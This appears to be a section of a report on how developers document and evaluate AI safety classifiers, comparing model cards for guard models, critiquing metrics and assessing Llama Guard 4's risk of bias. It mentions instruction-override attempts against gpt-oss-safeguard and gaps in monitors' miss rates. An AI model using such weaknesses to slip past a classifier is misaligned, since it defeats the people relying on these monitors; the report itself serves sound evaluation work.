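*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical answers, publishes rates but restricts access to the original scenarios. Its public release includes the risk categories, the labelling instructions, results by model and field, and edited descriptions of the scenarios, with placeholders replacing sensitive details. This is enough for readers to judge the method and see where models do badly.

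Withholding examples makes a study harder to check. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) publishes a probe's scores under anonymous identifiers but withholds the prompts, and it acknowledges that this limits how far others can reconstruct the study. A reader can recalculate the error rates but can't judge whether a "harmful" prompt deserved the label. Labels can affect results as much as the detector does, as Afrasyab's results with two judges showed.

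Vetted evaluators can check the failures that a developer doesn't publish. Waibl and colleagues put their four datasets behind an access request, partly because one contains harmful answers. Evaluators of unpublished failures should be independent of both the developer and its competitors. They should also be free to publish whether they agree with the stated rates, so that customers can see the result of the check.

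Software security offers a model for delaying publication. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (2026) catalogues commands that programs can send to the core of the Linux operating system. Its public version describes the structure of the code but omits the fields that would point to likely flaws. Anyone could work out each omitted entry from public code, but the full list would save an attacker a lot of searching. If the researchers confirm a serious flaw, they follow coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maintainers before the public.

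Detectors fit this model imperfectly. A programmer can often fix a software flaw with a specific change and confirm that it is gone, but retraining a guard may only reduce the error rate on a failure class, and a later version may bring the problem back. Developers who wait for a complete repair may never publish, so they should agree on a publication date with the evaluators when the problem is first reported. On that date, they should publish the failure class and its error rate, even if the repair is unfinished. The examples can stay restricted for longer.

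## What current releases disclose

Customers who want to know where a safety classifier fails usually start with its model card, a short document that developers publish alongside a model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, with fixed sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". It became popular after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it. Meta, IBM and NVIDIA publish model cards for their safety classifiers. OpenAI published a technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard, and Alibaba's Qwen team published one for Qwen3Guard.

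### What reviews of model cards find

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 things that developers should explain according to ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. Five of the cards had been praised in earlier studies, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

All ten cards covered the quality of the data, training or results. None explained what makes the model more or less accurate, even though the 2019 format has a section for this. None described how the developers would keep the model accurate after release. Four described how users could reduce risks, and all four were among the praised cards. Ten cards is a small sample, and none was for a safety classifier. The reviewers recorded only whether a topic appeared, so a brief mention could count as much as a full explanation.

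*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a larger study from 2022 in which fewer than half of the models had a model card. Developers had filled in the section on risks, limitations and biases in under 20% of the cards, and the training section much more often. The format already had a place for the missing information, so a longer form would not fix the problem by itself. Medical authors likewise skip checklist items that take extra work.

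Under a newer standard in the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, which is part of what a detector's developers should report. NVIDIA's summary for its general Nemotron models lists public datasets, types of content and languages. A developer could complete the whole summary without describing a test set. The Judge Card that Weng and colleagues proposed records how testers ran a model as a judge rather than its training data.

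### Six detectors compared

The table below covers five detectors with public weights and one closed classifier, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI published a few of Safety Reasoner's scores in its report on gpt-oss-safeguard.

The Llama Guard 4 column is based on Meta's model card, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces, and on Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Both OpenAI columns are based on OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen3Guard column covers the generative version, as described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The last two columns are based on IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), respectively.

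| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Granite Guardian 4.1 | Nemotron 3.5 | Safety Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | April 2025 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Oct 2025 |
| Intended use | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partly |
| Development data | Partly | Partly | Reported | Partly | Reported | Not found |
| Labelling | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |
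| Test prevalence | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Overlap checks | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| External validation | Not found | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Calibration | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Threshold | Partly | Not found | Reported | Partly | Partly | Not found |
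| Confidence intervals | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Groups and languages | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |
| Substrate | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |
| Failure classes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Funding | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

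"Not found" applies only to the documents named above. IBM's earlier paper, *Granite Guardian* (2024), has sections on training data, evaluation and limitations. NVIDIA publishes separate subcards on bias, explainability, safety and privacy.

Some of the marks are generous. "Reported" for external validation means the developer published a score on at least one benchmark from another group. Without an overlap check, outsiders can't be sure the benchmark wasn't used in development. For the threshold, "partly" means the sample code shows how to read a verdict, but the developer doesn't explain why it chose the operating point. OpenAI gets "partly" for confidence intervals because it states that one difference between two models is not statistically significant.

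#### What developers do well

All five open releases explain what the detector is for. OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, IBM Research warns that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, and Meta defines each of Llama Guard 4's fourteen harm categories. The Qwen team gives the size of its training set (1.19 million samples), the share in each language and how it wrote the examples.

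Several developers also publish unfavorable results. In IBM's table, the new Granite Guardian has an average F1 of 0.79 on safety benchmarks, compared with 0.81 for the version it replaces. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 43% across seven languages other than English. NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 6.0% on images of documents and 0.1% on science diagrams. It also gives the number of images, so a reader can calculate a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 6.7% for the document rate.

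Open weights let outsiders fill some of the gaps. IBM's sample code retrieves the probabilities of the model's twenty most likely words at each step, which a customer could use to check calibration. Most of the calibration figures for guard models came from outside researchers who ran the models themselves. But outsiders can't search a company's private training data for test prompts, so only the developer can fill in the row on overlap.

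#### What is missing

Developers disclose much more about the detector than about the test. None of the six columns has an overlap check or a calibration result, although IBM describes Granite Guardian's yes/no judgements as "calibrated". Developers could report prevalence and confidence intervals with almost no extra work, because both need only the counts they used to calculate F1. An overlap check or a second round of labelling would take more work.

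The missing funding statements matter least, since readers can assume that a company paid to test its own product.

The reporting for gpt-oss-safeguard has a more serious gap on groups and languages. OpenAI tested the model in 14 languages and on a bias benchmark, but only as a chatbot answering questions. Eight of the ten tables in its report cover this use, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI says it wanted to check that chatbot use was safe because anyone can download the model and use it that way. That is a good reason to run those tests, but a customer who wants to moderate posts in Hindi still has no figure for how well the model does this.

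One of the chatbot tests, in which the user's message tries to override an instruction in the system message, probably matters for moderation. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of these attempts and the smaller one 51.2%, both worse than the ordinary gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because users don't talk to the classifier directly, but the classifier reads text that users wrote, and some of them will try to give it instructions. OpenAI should repeat the test with a real moderation policy in the system message.

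When a developer doesn't publish a detector's settings, later researchers have to choose their own. *PGuard* (2026) describes this problem for HiddenDetect and NExT-Guard, which had no official settings, so the researchers had to calibrate both before the comparison. A poor choice of settings could make a detector look worse than it is.

### Reported figures that can still mislead

#### Choosing the better mode for each benchmark

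Qwen3Guard sorts text into "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen Team tested both modes on seven sets of English prompts, then averaged the better score from each set. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.0% by this method, three points ahead of the best competitor.

| | Average F1 on English prompts |
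|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each benchmark | 90.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode throughout | 86.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode throughout | 86.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8% |

The two fixed-mode averages come from the team's own table. A customer who kept to one mode would get about 86%, slightly less than with PolyGuard. The choice matters much less on English responses, because strict mode alone averages 83.6%, well above WildGuard's 79.9%.

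The team chose between the two modes by looking at the test scores, a practice that STARD-AI's question about thresholds is meant to reveal. It disclosed this by marking the average with an asterisk, and it published the scores for both modes, so readers can recalculate the average without that selection. The team has a reasonable case for its method, because benchmarks define harm differently and the two modes exist so that customers can choose the one that fits their policy. With enough labelled messages, a customer could find the right mode before deployment.

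Even a detailed description can be hard to follow. To create the "controversial" labels, the team split its training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and had them label the other half. An example got this label when the two models disagreed. The team explains that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one trained on extra safe examples. One of these statements is presumably a mistake, and anyone repeating the method would have to guess which.

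#### Scores on unpublished policies

For its main internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
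| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped on this test, since both gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the models they came from by more than 11 points. But a classifier that scores 46.3% could be mediocre or good, depending on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't give. If errors were independent, that score would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 93% with ten.

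The public benchmarks only partly solve the problem. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 set and a short handwritten prompt for ToxicChat, but the report includes neither text. A customer who ran gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat and got a different F1 couldn't tell whether the policy or the model caused the difference.

#### A test set with only harmful cases

NVIDIA reports 55% accuracy and an F1 of 71% for Nemotron 3.5 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of prompts with images. These figures fit a test in which every case is harmful. In such a test, accuracy equals recall, precision is always 100%, and F1 is 2 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) = 71%. The model therefore seems to have missed 45% of the cases, which would be hard to guess from the F1 alone. For sets like this, developers should report recall and leave out F1.

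#### Two cards for one name

NVIDIA has a second card for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on the website where it hosts the model, and the two cards have different results.

| | Hugging Face card | Hosted card |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on XSTest prompts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 on VLGuard prompts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| F1 on RTVLM prompts | Not listed | 0.38 |
| Supported languages | 12 | 9 |

The most likely explanation is that the hosted card describes an earlier version. Its download instructions are for a model with a different name, and the command has "TBD" in place of the version number. The Hugging Face card lists version 1.2. Customers who use the hosted model can't tell from NVIDIA's page which scores apply to it. A score is of little use unless the reader knows which version produced it, but both cards would count as well documented on most checklists.

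### A risk-of-bias assessment of Llama Guard 4

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 lists a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for checking a general chatbot's answers in English. The card doesn't give the share of unsafe cases in the test set, but a reader can estimate it from these figures.

#### Working out the prevalence

F1 depends on recall, the false positive rate and prevalence:

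F1 = (2 × prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × (1 + recall) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Solving for the odds that a case is unsafe gives

odds = (F1 × false positive rate) / (2 × recall − F1 × (1 + recall))

Meta's figures give odds of (0.61 × 0.11) / (1.38 − 0.61 × 1.69) = 0.192, or a prevalence of about 16%. Allowing for rounding in the three figures, the range is 15% to 17%.

This calculation is exact only if Meta pooled all the cases before calculating the measures. According to the card, each figure is an equally weighted average over thirteen harm categories. If Meta averaged thirteen separate F1 scores, the 16% could be very inaccurate. For example, suppose the categories were the same size and had the same recall and false positive rate, but half had 50% unsafe cases and the other half 7.5%. The average F1 would still be 61%, but 29% of all cases would be unsafe.

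Meta tested Llama Guard 3 on the same data, so its results offer a rough check. Its recall of 65%, false positive rate of 14% and F1 of 53% imply a prevalence of 15%. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that Meta pooled the cases. With STARD-AI's table of four counts, readers could calculate prevalence directly.

If 16% of the answers in the test were unsafe, about 55% of Llama Guard 4's alerts were correct. With the same error rates, only about 6% would be correct on traffic where 1% of answers are unsafe.

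#### The four domains

| PROBAST+AI domain | Risk of bias | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Unclear | Nobody outside Meta knows how it collected the test cases |
| Predictors | Low | The guard receives the same kind of input in testing and in use |
| Outcome | Unclear | The policy is public, but the labelling method is not |
| Analysis | Unclear for verdicts, high for scores | The size of the test set and any overlap are unknown, and there are no calibration results |

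**Participants and data sources.** Meta describes the test data only as an in-house set. The form that NVIDIA adds to the card lists the test data's collection method as "Undisclosed". An assessor would have to answer "no information" to the questions about sources and exclusions. The risk of bias in this domain is therefore unclear rather than high, because Meta may have sampled the cases carefully.

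**Predictors.** Meta publishes the prompt format for checking a chatbot's reply, which includes the user's message and the reply. A guard that checks finished replies has both when it runs. Meta doesn't state whether it shortened long conversations, but an assessor could reasonably answer "probably yes" to the questions in this domain.

**Outcome.** Meta's written definitions of harm are a strength because readers can see what "unsafe" is supposed to mean. But the labelling method for the test data is also "Undisclosed", so readers don't know whether people or models assigned the labels, how often annotators agreed, or whether annotators had seen an earlier guard model's output.

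**Analysis.** Meta used a separate test set, so the figures are probably not just apparent performance. The number of test cases is unknown, as is any overlap with the training data, which includes material from two earlier guards. A team that uses only the guard's "safe" and "unsafe" labels doesn't need calibration, so for that team the risk of bias is unclear. For a team that wants to treat the guard's scores as probabilities, the missing calibration is a known fault in the evaluation, and "high risk" is the fairer rating.

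The overall rating for the company's chatbot is therefore "unclear". Meta could probably settle most of the open questions in a paragraph.

An unclear rating doesn't mean the published figure is too high. The Qwen Team tested Llama Guard 4 on seven sets of English responses and found an average F1 of 67.5%, above Meta's own 61%. Prevalence may explain some of the difference. At Meta's reported error rates, F1 would be 77% on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. If Meta's set was about 16% unsafe, Meta chose a more realistic test, which lowered its reported F1.

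A separate problem is that Meta's comparison with its older models combines the effect of better classification with the effect of processing more images. Llama Guard 4's recall on prompts with several images is 20 points higher than the previous vision model's, but the older model can handle only one image, so Meta gave it just the last one. Meta discloses this in the model card, and customers replacing the old model would see the same benefit.

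#### Applicability

The chatbot company would have some concern about the test cases, because they give every harm category equal weight, which is unlikely to match the company's traffic. It would have little concern about the inputs. But a company that wanted to screen users' requests would have high concern, because Meta has published error rates only for answers.

A hospital would also have high concern about the outcome. Llama Guard 4's sixth category covers answers with specialised medical advice, so a medical chatbot could break the policy in normal use. The hospital can see this problem only because Meta published the category definitions, and it would help a great deal if Meta described the test data as openly.

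### An outside comparison by Artificial Analysis

In 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The main result for each model was the average of its F1 scores on the three datasets. The firm also charted recall and the share of safe prompts that each model allowed.

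Artificial Analysis ran each model as its developer recommends and published every prompt it wrote itself. Publishing the prompts is especially useful for ShieldGemma, Google's guard, which applies a guideline that the tester supplies. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad guideline that covers more than the four categories ShieldGemma advertises, so readers can see that ShieldGemma's score is for a harder task than the one Google describes. The firm labels two general-purpose gpt-oss models as exploratory because they have no official prompt for safety classification.

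The comparison meets some of the clinical reporting items well and others not at all.

| STARD-AI topic | Reported? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the test, for replication | Reported | Prompts, temperature and serving software |
| Source of the cases | Reported | Three named public datasets, with the number of prompts from each |
| Exclusions | Partly | It dropped rows without usable labels, but gives no breakdown by class |
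| Reference standard | Partly | It used the datasets' own labels, with little detail on the annotators |
| Prevalence | Partly | About 7% for ToxicChat and 44% for XSTest |
| Indeterminate results | Not found | No rule for replies without a readable verdict |
| Four counts and confidence intervals | Not found | Only summary measures |
| Funding | Partly | The partnership is clear, but not what NVIDIA paid for or decided |

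The average F1 is hard to interpret because prevalence differs so much between the datasets. Detector A, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, would have an F1 of 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest. Equal weighting stops the large ToxicChat set from dominating the average, but it makes each XSTest prompt count about eleven times as much as each ToxicChat prompt. XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so if measured recall is 90%, true recall could be anywhere from 85% to 93%.

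The results also don't cover answers. Artificial Analysis tested only prompts, so a company looking for an output guard needs different evidence.

NVIDIA's involvement is a reason for caution because four of the tested models are NVIDIA's, some of them run in several modes. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. The three datasets look like standard choices because the Qwen team also used them all, although two appear on NVIDIA's own card for Nemotron 3.5, which could suggest a choice that favours its models. The published prompts are the best protection against bias, because anyone can rerun the open models and check the scores. Readers still need to know whether NVIDIA helped choose the datasets or could have stopped publication. In medicine, authors are expected to describe the funder's role for this reason.

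All three datasets were public before most of these guards came out, and Artificial Analysis reports no check for overlap with any of the guards' training data. WildGuard has a particular advantage because the same institute, AI2, built both it and WildGuardTest.

### Why developers leave things out

Meta leaves competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results because they usually follow different safety policies, which would make direct comparisons unfair. Qwen3Guard's scores support this argument. The 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.4% on the Aegis prompts in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation set loose mode scores higher, at 81.3% compared with 68.8%. Changing how this one guard treats borderline messages moves its F1 by 12 to 15 points, so a gap of that size between two companies' guards may be due entirely to their different policies.

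Meta had already addressed the problem of differing policies when it evaluated Llama Guard 3, whose card appears in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. It gave GPT-4 Meta's own list of harms so that it could compare the two models on the same policy. It also reported results on XSTest and a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The Llama Guard 4 card includes none of these. Differences in policy also don't justify withholding the number of test cases or the share that were unsafe.

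NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) notes that most open safety models come without their training or evaluation data, and that the problem is worse for images and videos because many have restrictive licences. Such licences are a good reason not to release someone else's photographs, but a developer can still describe them, count them and report how annotators labelled them. NVIDIA released a safety dataset with the model, including images and the written reasoning it used in training.

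Appel reports that effort is an important reason developers don't complete documentation, especially when the writer isn't a machine learning expert. This is a fair reason for a small team, and tools that fill in part of a card could help. It is less convincing for companies with the resources to train guards on more than a million examples. Their evaluation software could print the four counts and confidence intervals on every run.

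Some companies don't explain why they leave details out. *TRACE* lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard but has no number for Llama Guard 2 or 3. A company may reasonably keep parts of its training data private, since competitors could learn from a detailed account of it, but they would learn very little from the size of a test set. Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it applies mainly to the harmful requests that a hosted detector misses, not to its calibration or margins of error.

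Closed classifiers can be better documented than Safety Reasoner. Anthropic doesn't release the Claude Code monitor, but it has published error rates for both stages and reported how few real cases the miss rate is based on.
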